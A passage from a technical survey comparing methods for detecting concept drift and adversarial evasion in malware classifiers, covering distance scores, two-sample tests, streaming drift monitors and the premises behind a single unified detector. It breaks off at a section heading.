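A training image with the same embedding adds 1 to this sum, one at a distance of σ adds 0.37, and one at 2σ adds 0.02. A low total means few images of the predicted class resemble the new one.

Feinman and colleagues combined this density with the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout. The combined detector separated adversarial images from ordinary and randomly noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.93 for handwritten digits, 0.90 for house numbers and 0.86 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They did not test it on unfamiliar or drifted data.

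One of these attacks kept altering the image well past the decision boundary, much as the stronger attack by Li and colleagues did with Android malware. On CIFAR-10, the altered image had higher dropout uncertainty than the original in only 4% of cases, but lower density in 98.8%. Measuring distance from the training data can therefore expose some of the classifier's confident errors. However, Feinman and colleagues warn that density may not work when an altered image lands very close to the wrong class.

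Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed one score for both jobs. (Out-of-distribution samples come from a different population than the training data.) They wrote that they knew of no earlier detector that worked well on both. Their score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

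where f(x) is the embedding, μ_c the average embedding of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how embeddings vary around their class averages. Lee and colleagues use the negative of this number, so that familiar images score higher.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.04 in another, a deviation of 2 in the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score, while a deviation of 1 in the second adds 1²/0.04 = 25. The Mahalanobis distance thus corrects for the spread in each direction, which it assumes is the same for all classes, whereas CADE corrects for how widely each class is spread.

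Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the score could detect pictures of house numbers. They set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, so it wrongly flagged the other 5%, a rate far too high for most malware teams. The score detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for prediction confidence. Combining scores from several layers of the network and slightly adjusting each image before scoring it raised the detection rate to 96.4%. Against four kinds of adversarial attack on the same classifier, the AUROC ranged from 0.92 to more than 0.99.

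However, the "unified" detector used the same formula with different settings for the two jobs. Lee and colleagues chose how much weight to give each layer by training on examples of what the detector had to find, either out-of-distribution or adversarial images. When they tuned the out-of-distribution detector on adversarial images alone, the results barely changed for some combinations of classifier and data. But for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the share of house numbers detected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

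Tuning a detector on one attack could also make it fail on another. Lee and colleagues retested Feinman's density measure combined with prediction confidence. On one network, the AUROC against a particular attack was 0.97 when the detector had trained on that attack, but 0.03, far worse than guessing, when it had trained on a simpler one. The simpler attack probably lowered the classifier's confidence while the other raised it, so the detector had learned to treat high confidence as a sign of a clean image. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was above 0.99 in both cases.

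### What the embedding leaves out

The Mahalanobis distance works well partly because of information that the classifier hardly uses. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) splits the 512-dimensional embeddings of a CIFAR-10 classifier into the nine directions in which they vary most and the other 503. It tests how well each set of directions can classify the CIFAR-10 photographs and detect house numbers as anomalies.

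| Directions | Classification accuracy | AUROC for house numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| The nine with the most variation | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| The other 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The 503 directions were nearly useless for classifying photographs but slightly better than the full set at detecting unfamiliar ones. Ordinary photographs vary little in these directions, so the Mahalanobis distance gives even small deviations a large weight. Euclidean distance, which CADE and kernel density use, gives these deviations little weight and reached only 0.893.

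A network trained only to separate classes may discard features that do not help separate them, and a drifted file may differ from older files in those features. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that scores from earlier layers often detected unusual images better than scores from the last layer.

CADE's decoder offers some protection, because the encoder has to keep enough information to rebuild the file. But seven numbers can't preserve everything in 1,340 features, and much of the information is removed before training starts. Yang and colleagues removed Android features with a variance below 0.003. For a yes/no feature, that excludes anything found in fewer than about 0.3% of the training apps. The monitor also can't use a feature that appears only in newer apps. If a new family's most distinctive trait is a function that almost no earlier app called, CADE can detect the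 family only through its other features.

He et al. criticise CADE for learning its embeddings independently of the classifier, which means it may miss changes that matter to that classifier. Distance in the classifier's own embedding is more closely related to what determines the verdict, but it can fail to reflect changes in anything the classifier doesn't use.

### Choosing files for analysts to label

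In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) found another problem when they applied CADE's method to data in which most apps were benign. They trained a contrastive autoencoder on benign apps and two malware families, then added a third family, Admogo. About half of the Admogo apps landed in or near the benign region. Ordinary contrastive learning separates malware families from each other just as it separates malware from benign apps, so the network doesn't learn what malicious apps have in common.

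Their hierarchical version sets a different target for each kind of pair:

| Pair | Target distance | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same malware family | As small as possible | d |
| Two different malware families, or two benign apps | At most m | max(0, d − m) |
| One malicious app and one benign app | At least 2m | max(0, 2m − d) |

The network's training loss is an ordinary classification loss plus the average penalty for each kind of pair. In the new embedding, the Admogo apps were among the other malware, although the training data did not include that family.

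Chen and colleagues choose apps for labelling by computing a "pseudo loss" for each new app. They find the app's nearest neighbours in the training data, assume the classifier's verdict on the app is right, and calculate the last two penalties in the table. They then add the weighted classification loss for the same verdict. Analysts label the apps with the highest totals.

Suppose m is 1 and the classifier calls an app benign. Two benign neighbours at distances of 0.8 and 1.2 give penalties of 0 and 0.2, an average of 0.1. Two malicious neighbours at 0.9 and 1.1 give penalties of 1.1 and 0.9, an average of 1.0. The distance part of the pseudo loss is the sum of these averages, 1.1, mostly because the malicious neighbours are too close to an app the classifier calls benign.

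Chen and colleagues tested this on two Android collections in which about 90% of the apps were benign. In each, they trained on the first year's apps, tuned the method on the next six months and then tested it on later months, adding newly labelled apps every month. The table shows average error rates with 200 new labels a month.

| Classifier and score | Malware missed, 2013–2018 | False positives | Malware missed, 2020–2021 | False positives |
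| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, plain uncertainty | 14.1% | 0.86% | 40.3% | 0.37% |
| Linear, CADE's score | 21.7% | 0.67% | 51.3% | 0.78% |
| Neural network on improved CADE embeddings, CADE's score | 11.8% | 0.80% | 40.2% | 0.46% |
| Linear, Transcendent's credibility | 16.2% | 0.61% | 40.9% | 0.38% |
| Linear on hierarchical embeddings, Transcendent's credibility | 13.5% | 0.52% | 28.5% | 0.50% |
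| Full hierarchical method, pseudo loss | 9.4% | 0.48% | 27.7% | 0.39% |

Apps selected using CADE's score, as originally designed, were less useful than those selected by plain uncertainty. On the newer collection, computing Transcendent's credibility on the hierarchical embeddings instead of the original features cut the share of missed malware from 40.9% to 28.5%. Switching to the full method with the pseudo loss reduced it only slightly further. The embedding therefore mattered much more than the scoring formula on that collection, while both helped on the older one.

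Better selection can improve a classifier's performance, as it did with the ransomware family Mecor. In June 2014, both the full method and the linear classifier with plain uncertainty missed every Mecor app, and the family accounted for 47% of the missed malware. The full method selected some Mecor apps for labelling, and its F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month. Plain uncertainty selected none, and the linear classifier's performance stayed poor for the rest of the year.

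These results measure how well the classifier performs after analysts have labelled the selected apps, not how many drifted apps the score detects. He et al. tested the score as a detector of new families and found that DREAM's average AUROC was 13.6% higher. They also note that an operator can't simply add the hierarchical method to an existing classifier, because the method is itself a classifier.

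### Distance scores and adversarial malware

Yang et al. and Chen et al. excluded evasion attacks from their studies, so their results concern only drift. Feinman's and Lee's detectors were tested against attacks, but on images. *Learn to Adapt* (2022), which also uses contrastive learning to detect drift, notes that CADE's original evaluation did not include drift caused by an attacker.

A bachelor's thesis, *Detecting Adversarial Malware Examples as Concept Drift* (2021), filled part of this gap by applying CADE to adversarial Android malware. It used several classifiers and attacks in both feature space and problem space. Neither CADE nor the classifiers had been trained on adversarial examples. CADE flagged the altered malware much more often than unaltered files, even when the changes were small.

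One plausible reason is that CADE's embedding is separate from the classifier. An attack that moves a file across the classifier's decision boundary does not necessarily move it close to the centre of CADE's benign class. Distance measured in the classifier's own last layer gives less protection, because a strong attack may place the file among benign ones there. The pseudo loss has the same weakness. If all the file's neighbours are benign and within a distance of m, the distance part of the loss is zero, and a confident verdict adds almost nothing to it.

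The thesis result makes CADE the best-supported of these scores for detecting both drift and adversarial malware, though the evidence comes from separate experiments. The result also depends on what the attacker knows, since an attacker with full knowledge of both the classifier and CADE could evade both at once. Earlier image detectors had the same weakness. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) reports that Carlini and Wagner broke all ten detectors they tested.

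Adding a second score may not help with both problems. When Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the Mahalanobis distance with a score based on prediction confidence, the combination detected unfamiliar images better but became less reliable against attacks it had not trained on.

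## Comparing batches of files with statistical tests

Distance scores can miss altered malware that lands among benign files. A two-sample test, which compares a batch of files with a reference set, may still detect the change if the batch contains many such files.

### Three measures of difference

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per file, such as the classifier's score. F_ref(z) is the share of reference files with a score of z or less, and F_batch(z) is the same share for the batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

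D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_batch(z)|

Suppose five reference files score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and five batch files score 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Three of the five reference files score 0.5 or less, but only one of the five batch files does, so the two fractions differ by 0.4. No other cutoff gives a larger gap. With m reference files and n batch files, the largest gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m). For two sets of five, this threshold is roughly 0.86, so a gap of 0.4 could easily be chance. When the reference set is much larger than the batch, the threshold is about 1.36/√n.

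A monitor can run this test on every feature, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With the 2,381 features of the EMBER format, a level of 0.05 becomes 0.000021. This raises the constant from 1.36 to only about 2.39, so the monitor needs about three times as many files in the batch to detect the same gap.

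Testing features one at a time can't detect a change in how they combine. Suppose half of all apps ask to send text messages and half ask to read contacts. In the reference set, the same apps ask for both, and in the new batch no app does. Each feature is as common as before, so no KS test detects the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole feature vectors and can detect this change. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two files are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

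k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical files and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the batch) − 2 · (average k between the two).

If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0. If files from different sets are less alike, with an average similarity of 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The constant σ controls how fast similarity fades with distance, and researchers often set it to the median distance between files. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

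Energy distance works with the distances themselves, so there is no σ to choose:

D² = 2 · E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are random reference files, Y and Y′ are random files from the batch, and E is the average. If the reference scores are 0 and 0.2 and the batch scores are 0.8 and 1.0, the average distance is 0.8 between the sets and 0.1 within each (counting a file's zero distance from itself), so D² is 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4.

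### Features or classifier outputs

A monitor can test the classifier's outputs instead of thousands of features. This is called black-box shift detection, because it needs no access to the classifier's internals. The original justification applies to label shift. If a classifier flags 94% of malware and 1% of benign files, it will flag 10.3% of all files when malware makes up 10% of the traffic, and 19.6% when it makes up 20%. The share of flagged files must change when the share of malware does, unless the classifier flags both classes at the same rate.

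Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested whether the method also works for other shifts. They changed 10%, 50% or all of the test images in two standard collections and measured how often various tests detected the change at a significance level of 0.05. KS tests on the outputs detected 47% of all the changes with 50 images and 70% with 1,000. On the raw pixels, KS tests detected 26% and 54%, and MMD did about as well.

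The table shows how often tests on the outputs detected particular changes, by the number of test images.

| Change | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 60% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Adversarial alteration | 40% | 53% | 83% | 90% |
| Fewer images of one class | 7% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Slight random noise | 3% | 7% | 10% | 10% |

The same test detected both natural and adversarial shifts, and the adversarial one was harder to detect than some shifts and easier than others. The best MMD method, which first compressed the images with an autoencoder, detected the adversarial shift only 40% of the time with 1,000 images.

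Rabanser and colleagues do not offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks. Many different inputs give the same output, so the inputs can change without changing the outputs. They expect this to be rare when nobody is trying to cause it, but someone attacking a malware classifier chooses the output. Malware that receives a typical benign score changes the score distribution in the same way as a week with slightly less malware and slightly more benign software.

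*Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection* (Saha, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) also used outputs, but compared each image only with others of its predicted class. This allowed it to work with sets of one to 20 images. On small colour photographs, energy distance separated altered from ordinary images with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.94 for single images, depending on the attack, and between 0.87 and 0.95 for sets of 20. For a single image, however, energy distance depends only on the image's average distance from the reference images, so the test becomes a distance score like those in the previous section.

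### Following a stream

Some monitors update after every file instead of waiting for a batch. The oldest ones track the classifier's errors, so they need a label for every file. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) computes the error rate p_t over the first t files and its standard deviation, s_t = √(p_t(1 − p_t)/t). It stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_t and s_t when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p_t + s_t reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min.

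Suppose the minimum came after 1,000 files, with an error rate of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. The drift threshold is then 7.07%. If the classifier gets just over 8% of the next 1,000 files wrong, the overall error rate rises to about 6.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.55 points, and DDM signals drift. An error rate just under 7% on those files would have been enough for a warning.

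Because DDM averages over the whole stream, a long stable period makes it slow to react. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results and tries cutting it at different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a statistical bound, it declares drift and drops the older part. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. EDDM tracks how many files pass between errors, and KSWIN uses a KS test to compare the newest part of a fixed-size window with the rest.

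Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022), in *Fast & Furious*, compared all four on the Drebin apps and on 284,268 apps from AndroZoo, in the order in which VirusTotal first saw them. After each alarm, they rebuilt the classifier and its list of features from recent apps. These are the results for a random forest:

| Monitor | Drebin: F1 | Alarms | AndroZoo: F1 | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
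| DDM | 80.5% | 9 | 69.9% | 24 |
| EDDM | 82.9% | 14 | 39.3% | 17 |
| ADWIN | 84.4% | 18 | 75.1% | 50 |
| KSWIN | 83.0% | 9 | 73.2% | 50 |

ADWIN did best here, although KSWIN had the best average when Ceschin and colleagues repeated the experiment from ten different starting points. The number of alarms is a poor guide to a monitor's value. When Ceschin and colleagues only updated the random forest after an alarm, EDDM raised 118 alarms on AndroZoo instead of 17, and the F1 score was still 39.5%. With a linear classifier on Drebin, KSWIN raised one alarm and had an F1 score of 88.5%, while ADWIN raised 14 and had a score of 88.7%.

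The alarms probably mattered so little in that case because the classifier also learned from each app's label straight after classifying it. In practice, labels arrive late, so these scores are an upper limit on how well error-based monitors would do.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) proposed a monitor that needs labels only after it detects a possible change. It tracks margin density, the share of files that fall in the classifier's region of uncertainty. For a linear support vector machine with weights w and offset b, a file x is in this region if |w·x + b| ≤ 1. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, Sethi and Kantardzic typically count files whose two class probabilities differ by at most 0.5, meaning that the probability of the file being malicious is between 0.25 and 0.75.

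The monitor, called MD3, sets S(x) to 1 for a file inside the region and 0 for any other file, and updates a running average:

MD_t = λ · MD_(t−1) + (1 − λ) · S(x_t), with λ = (N − 1)/N

A larger N gives older files more weight in the average. If MD_t moves more than a chosen number of standard deviations (two in the main experiments) from its value on the training data, MD3 requests labels for the next files (N by default). It retrains the classifier only if accuracy on those files has fallen significantly.

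Sethi and Kantardzic compared margin density with a test that measures how much the feature histograms of old and new data differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used a support vector machine and artificial data with two features.

| Change in the data | Rise in error rate | Change in margin density | Feature difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards the decision boundary | 0.05 | +0.42 | 0.58 |
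| Away from the boundary | 0 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Large shift in all features, ending far from the boundary | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.69 |

The feature test gave the same value for a harmful and a harmless change, while margin density responded only to the harmful one. Sethi and Kantardzic report that, on six datasets with artificial drift and four from cybersecurity, margin density raised far fewer false alarms than the feature test and performed comparably to a monitor with all the labels.

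The last row shows the method's weakness, since half of the verdicts became wrong but margin density barely changed because the classifier was confident about the files it got wrong. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drastic drift rare in practice. But the stronger attack in Li and colleagues' experiments also made the classifier confident in wrong verdicts on individual files, so margin density would probably miss it and respond only to attacks that leave files near the decision boundary.

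### Alarms as a trigger for retraining

Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared three label-free monitors on Android malware as triggers for retraining. They sorted the members of a malware family by date and split them into batches of 50. The first monitor runs an MMD two-sample test on each batch and the one before it. The second trains a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of a batch, and raises an alarm if the ratio of files outside to files inside changes too much in a later batch. The third groups the files of two neighbouring batches with k-means clustering and raises an alarm if the clusters are noticeably more or less distinct than those from the previous pair.

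These are the results for a small neural network with typical settings for each monitor:

| Retraining | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 82.5% | – |
| After every batch | 96.7% | 0% |
| After an alarm from the one-class machine | 94.9% | 65% |
| After an alarm from k-means | 94.8% | 58% |
| After an alarm from MMD | 93.8% | 69% |

The one-class machine was also by far the fastest, because it is retrained only after an alarm. Berruz Chungata and colleagues suggest that MMD may be more sensitive to statistical changes in general, while the one-class machine may be more sensitive to the changes that affect a classifier.

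The differences between the monitors are too small to settle that. The researchers chose the classifiers' settings on the test files and selected the monitors' settings by their results. They acknowledge that this makes the accuracies an upper limit for the classifiers. Retraining after every third batch without a monitor would save about as much work, but they did not try it, so it is unclear how much the timing of the alarms contributed.

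The task was also easier than monitoring real traffic. Each classifier separated one malware family from another, with no benign apps. Each batch contained a single family, so a change in that family affected the whole batch. Comparing a batch only with the previous one also makes slow drift hard to detect, because each step may be too small to notice.

### Altered Android malware in small sets

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) is the clearest early attempt to detect adversarial malware with a drift test. They argue that adversarial examples must come from a different distribution than the training data, since the classifier would otherwise classify them correctly. A two-sample test should therefore find the difference given enough examples. This argument does not establish how many are enough, and it does not account for the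 mistakes classifiers also make on ordinary data.

Grosse and colleagues reduced the Drebin data to 955 yes/no features and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. They used MMD with a Gaussian kernel to compare sets of altered vectors with sets of ordinary ones. They estimated each p-value from 10,000 bootstrap rounds and set the significance level at 0.05. They repeated every test 200 times with new random sets and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 tests found a difference. When both sets were ordinary, the tests found no difference about 95% of the time, as expected at this significance level.

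Sets of 10 altered vectors were enough to detect one attack, and sets of 50 were enough for the other three, even though two of the attacks changed only about two features per app. Attacks on handwritten digits were harder to detect. One needed sets of 100, and another, which changed about one pixel per image, escaped detection even in sets of 500.

The figure of 10 is of limited use because it comes from an attack that turned yes/no features into fractions, which no Android app can have. Grosse and colleagues point out that a simple check for values other than 0 and 1 would catch such vectors. Detecting the two attacks that changed whole features required sets of 50. Those attacks could also change any feature and did not have to produce a working app. Real malware might be harder to detect, because its features have to fit together as they do in other apps, or easier, because keeping the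 program working may take more changes.

The ordinary vectors came from a random split of the data, so the reference and test sets covered the same period. A deployed monitor would compare this month's files with older ones, and drift alone could make the test find a difference. Grosse and colleagues' measurements on digits suggest that the size of MMD would not distinguish drift from an attack. MMD was 0.105 between ordinary training and test images and at most 0.603 for the attacks, but it was 1.021 for images that were only blurred. Energy distance, by contrast, rose from 131 to as much as 214 for the attacks and stayed at 129 for the blurred images.

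The choice of kernel also matters. Carlini and Wagner later found that the test missed stronger attacks on images. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attributed much of this failure to the Gaussian kernel, which gives the same weight to every part of the data. They replaced it with a kernel that compares images by the features a trained classifier extracts, and tuned it to make the test as sensitive as possible. This version could distinguish altered colour photographs from ordinary ones, but they did not test it on malware.

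### An extra class for single files

A two-sample test cannot identify which files in a set an attacker has altered. Grosse and colleagues therefore added a third class, "outlier", to the classifier's usual two. They trained a first classifier, computed altered versions of its training files, and trained a second classifier to label these as outliers. On Drebin, this lowered accuracy on ordinary apps by only 0.2 percentage points, from 97.7%.

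The outlier class worked well on digits, where the second classifier labelled 84% of the images from one attack and more than 99% of those from another as outliers. On Drebin, an attacker with full knowledge of the new classifier could still evade it, but had to change up to 5.8 features per app on average instead of 2.3.

The outlier class gave better protection against attackers who could only practise on their own copy of the classifier. When that copy had no outlier class, 0.8% of the altered vectors evaded the real classifier, compared with 35.8% when it had one. Much of the protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing about the outlier class.

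An outlier class also learns from particular adversarial examples, so it may miss attacks that don't resemble them. On images of digits, a classifier trained on the subtler attack recognised most images from the cruder one, but one trained on the cruder attack labelled only 10% of images from the subtler one as outliers. Grosse and colleagues did not test the class on drifted files, but it may also do poorly there, since Yumlembam and colleagues' prior network, which also learned from adversarial examples, had weak results.

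### How ordinary files dilute an attack

The sets that Grosse and colleagues detected contained nothing but altered vectors. In a week's traffic, altered files are mixed with ordinary ones, and the mixture weakens any test. Suppose a share q of the batch is altered. Let F(z) be the share of ordinary files with a score of z or less, and G(z) the same share for altered files. The batch then has

F_batch(z) = (1 − q) · F(z) + q · G(z),

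so its gap from the reference distribution is

|F_batch(z) − F(z)| = q · |G(z) − F(z)| ≤ q.

The gap can't exceed q, even if a single score perfectly separates the altered files from all the others. With a large reference set, the 5% threshold of the KS test is 1.36/√n, so a gap of q reaches it when n = (1.36/q)².

| Share altered | Files needed in the batch | Altered files among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
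| 10% | 185 | 19 |
| 5% | 740 | 37 |
| 1% | 18,500 | 185 |
| 0.1% | 1,850,000 | 1,850 |

Random variation can cause a test to detect a smaller share of altered files or miss a larger one, but the threshold is the right order of magnitude. Detecting a share one-tenth as large requires a hundred times as many files. In a week of EMBER2024, with 50,500 files, the threshold is about 0.6%, or roughly 300 altered files.

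These numbers assume perfect separation, which would let a monitor flag altered files one by one without a batch test. A batch test is more useful when altered files look fairly ordinary, but the gap is then smaller. If the score distributions of altered and ordinary files differ by at most 0.5, the gap is at most q/2, and the batch needs four times as many files, or 74,000 for a share of 1%.

MMD follows the same rule, because mixing in ordinary files multiplies MMD² by q². If 50 vectors are enough when all of them are altered, a batch would need very roughly 5,000 files when 10% are altered and 500,000 when 1% are. Grosse and colleagues confirmed the direction of the effect: when they added ordinary inputs to their sets, the test missed more of the sets. Rabanser and colleagues saw the same effect across all their simulated shifts. With 200 images, tests on classifier outputs detected 70%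 of the shifts when every image had changed but only 28% when a tenth had. They suggest that outlier detection may work better when so few inputs have changed.

A monitor can work with fewer files if it checks only the region where attack files are likely to fall. Suppose 5% of ordinary files fall in the classifier's region of uncertainty, and an attack that stops near the boundary puts all its files there. If attack files make up 1% of a batch, the share of files in that region rises from about 5% to 6%. This rise exceeds two standard deviations once the batch has about 1,900 files, a tenth of what the KS test needs. However, the monitor misses attacks that put their files elsewhere.

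Larger batches also make harmless changes statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers generally treat as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this did not hurt the classifier. A malware monitor that receives 50,000 files a week would detect any change of more than about 0.6% in the score distribution, and an update to a popular app could cause a change that large.

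Near-identical files make false alarms even more likely. The usual permutation test assumes that the files are independent, and Gao and colleagues showed that its false-alarm rate rises above the chosen level when a set contains several altered versions of the same image. Malware families consist largely of similar variants. If a batch of 18,500 files were made up of groups of ten near-identical files, it would carry about as much information as 1,850 independent files, and the correct threshold would be a gap of about 3% rather than 1%. Gao and colleagues correct for this with the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that allows for dependence between examples.

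When these conditions hold, an alarm gives a useful lower limit on the size of a change. Suppose a batch of 18,500 independent files shows a gap of 3%. Chance accounts for at most about 1% at the 5% level, so at least 2% of the batch, or 370 files, must come from something other than the reference mix. That might be a large evasion campaign, a new malware family or an app update. The alarm is weak evidence about any one file, because if the true share is 2%, a file picked at random has a 98% chance of coming from the reference mix.

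To find the other 2%, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish the new batch from the reference set and show analysts the files it assigns to the new batch with the most confidence. In their image experiments, these examples helped show what had changed, and labelling them helped show whether the change was harmful. But the ranking also scores files individually, and altered malware that resembles ordinary benign software will not rank near the top.

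## The argument for a single detector, premise by premise

Several statistics have detected both drift and adversarial examples, including CADE's distance score on Android malware and two-sample tests on images. A single detector for both problems is attractive because an operator could fit it to ordinary files and would not have to predict what the next attack will look like. The case for it rests on five claims:

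1. Drifted files and adversarial files both come from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data.
2. Some statistic that an operator can compute at deployment, without labels, registers the difference.
3. The statistic moves far enough for both kinds of file that one threshold catches them at a tolerable false-alarm rate.
4. An attacker cannot bring the statistic back to normal without failing to evade the classifier or breaking the malware.
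5. A warning that does not distinguish drift from an attack is enough to act on.

### Unusual populations and ordinary files

Drift satisfies the first claim by definition, although strict concept drift requires a change only in the joint distribution of features and labels. For adversarial files, the main support comes from Grosse and colleagues, who argue that the classifier would label these files correctly if they followed the distribution it had learned. An altered malicious app is still malicious, so it belongs to the real malware distribution, but the classifier learned only an approximation of that distribution from its training data.

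This argument establishes only that misclassified malware, as a group, differs from malware in general. Suppose a classifier misses 60 of 1,000 unaltered malicious files from the training period. By the same reasoning, those 60 files come from a different distribution, because the classifier is wrong about all of them.

The argument also compares altered malware with the wrong class. When the classifier calls a file benign, the monitor has to judge whether the file looks like other benign files. If altered malware had exactly the same features as benign software, the classifier would call it benign, which is what happens in a successful attack. The argument therefore doesn't show that malware can't be altered to match benign software exactly.

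Even a large difference between two populations doesn't make any single file unusual. Suppose files come in only three feature patterns, and attackers always imitate the most common one:

| Feature pattern | Benign files | Altered malware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 0% |

A batch of 50 altered files would be easy to detect, because all 50 have pattern A and the chance that 50 random benign files would all have it is less than one in 100 billion. A single altered file is hard to detect, because pattern A is also the most common pattern among benign files. A monitor that flags every file with pattern A catches all the altered malware but also wrongly flags 60% of benign files. If it may wrongly flag only 0.2% of benign files, it can flag only one in 300 files with pattern A, chosen at random, and will catch one in 300 altered files.

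The total variation distance measures this limit. It is the largest gap between the shares of two populations that fall in any one set of feature vectors, here 100% − 60% = 0.4. For every monitor that judges files one at a time,

detection rate − false-flag rate ≤ total variation distance,

whatever statistic it uses. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves a related result for unfamiliar inputs whose distribution overlaps the ordinary one. In general, detecting them is not learnable, meaning that no algorithm is sure to approach the best possible error rate as its training data grow.

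### A statistic with a guarantee

The second claim has surprisingly strong support in theory. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove that one algorithm can protect a classifier against both covariate shift and an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. The algorithm, Rejectron, receives labelled training files and an unlabelled batch of new files, any number of which an attacker may have chosen. It works in four steps:

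1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training files.
2. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on every training file but disagrees with it on as many new files as possible.
3. Reject every file on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining files, and stop when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch.

Few errors remain because the search includes the correct labelling rule, which agrees with h on all the training files. If h's accepted verdicts were wrong for more than a share ε of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with h that often, and the search would have continued. With 50,000 new files and an ε of 1%, at most 500 accepted verdicts can be wrong, no matter who chose the files. Rejectron also rejects few ordinary files, since it never rejects a training file and ordinary new files resemble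 those.

An ensemble also uses disagreement among models that fit the training data, but its members are fixed before the new files arrive. Rejectron searches for the models that disagree most on the new batch. Examining the batch is necessary because an attacker who finds one misclassified file that a fixed monitor accepts can send thousands of copies, which look suspicious only as a group. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) extends its own guarantees for a similar kind of learning to test examples that an adversary chooses.

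The guarantee assumes that a fixed rule determines a file's label from its features, and that the chosen type of classifier can express this rule. This assumption fails whenever a malicious and a benign program share a feature vector, as in pattern A. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, under which the best available rule has an error rate η on both old and new files. In that case, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and false rejections below √η, up to a constant factor. If η is 1%, √η is 10%.

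The theorem also needs a great deal of data. With n training files and n new ones, the guaranteed ε is approximately

√(2d · log₂(2n) / n),

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the type of classifier is. For a weighted sum of the 2,381 Windows features, d is 2,382. A week of EMBER2024 has 50,500 files, which gives an ε of 1.25. Since no error rate can exceed 1, this guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 1% would take about 1.5 billion training files and as many new ones. Rejectron may do much better than its worst case, but Goldwasser and colleagues tested the approach only on handwritten letters.

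### What practical scores measure instead

The scores that are practical for operators to compute have no such guarantee. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of them don't measure whether an input comes from a new distribution. Uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose among the known classes, and distance in a classifier's embedding reflects how unusual a file is in the features the network learned for separating those classes. An input from a new distribution can therefore score as normal on both.

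In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, so it placed them in the same region. They also trained classifiers directly on the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how well any distance score could do. Even these classifiers could not fully separate the two on the harder image collections, so part of the error comes from the embedding and a better distance formula cannot remove it.

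Estimating the probability of the whole input doesn't necessarily help. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) discusses Glow, a network that learns to assign a likelihood to every possible image. After training on the photographs in CIFAR-10, Glow assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the training photographs. A monitor that flagged unlikely images would therefore have been more likely to flag the training photographs than the house numbers.

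These failures don't refute the claim that every difference shows up in some statistic, and an operator who has examples of a change can usually find a statistic that shows it. But the designer of a single detector must choose its statistic before anyone has seen next year's malware or the next attack.

### One threshold for both

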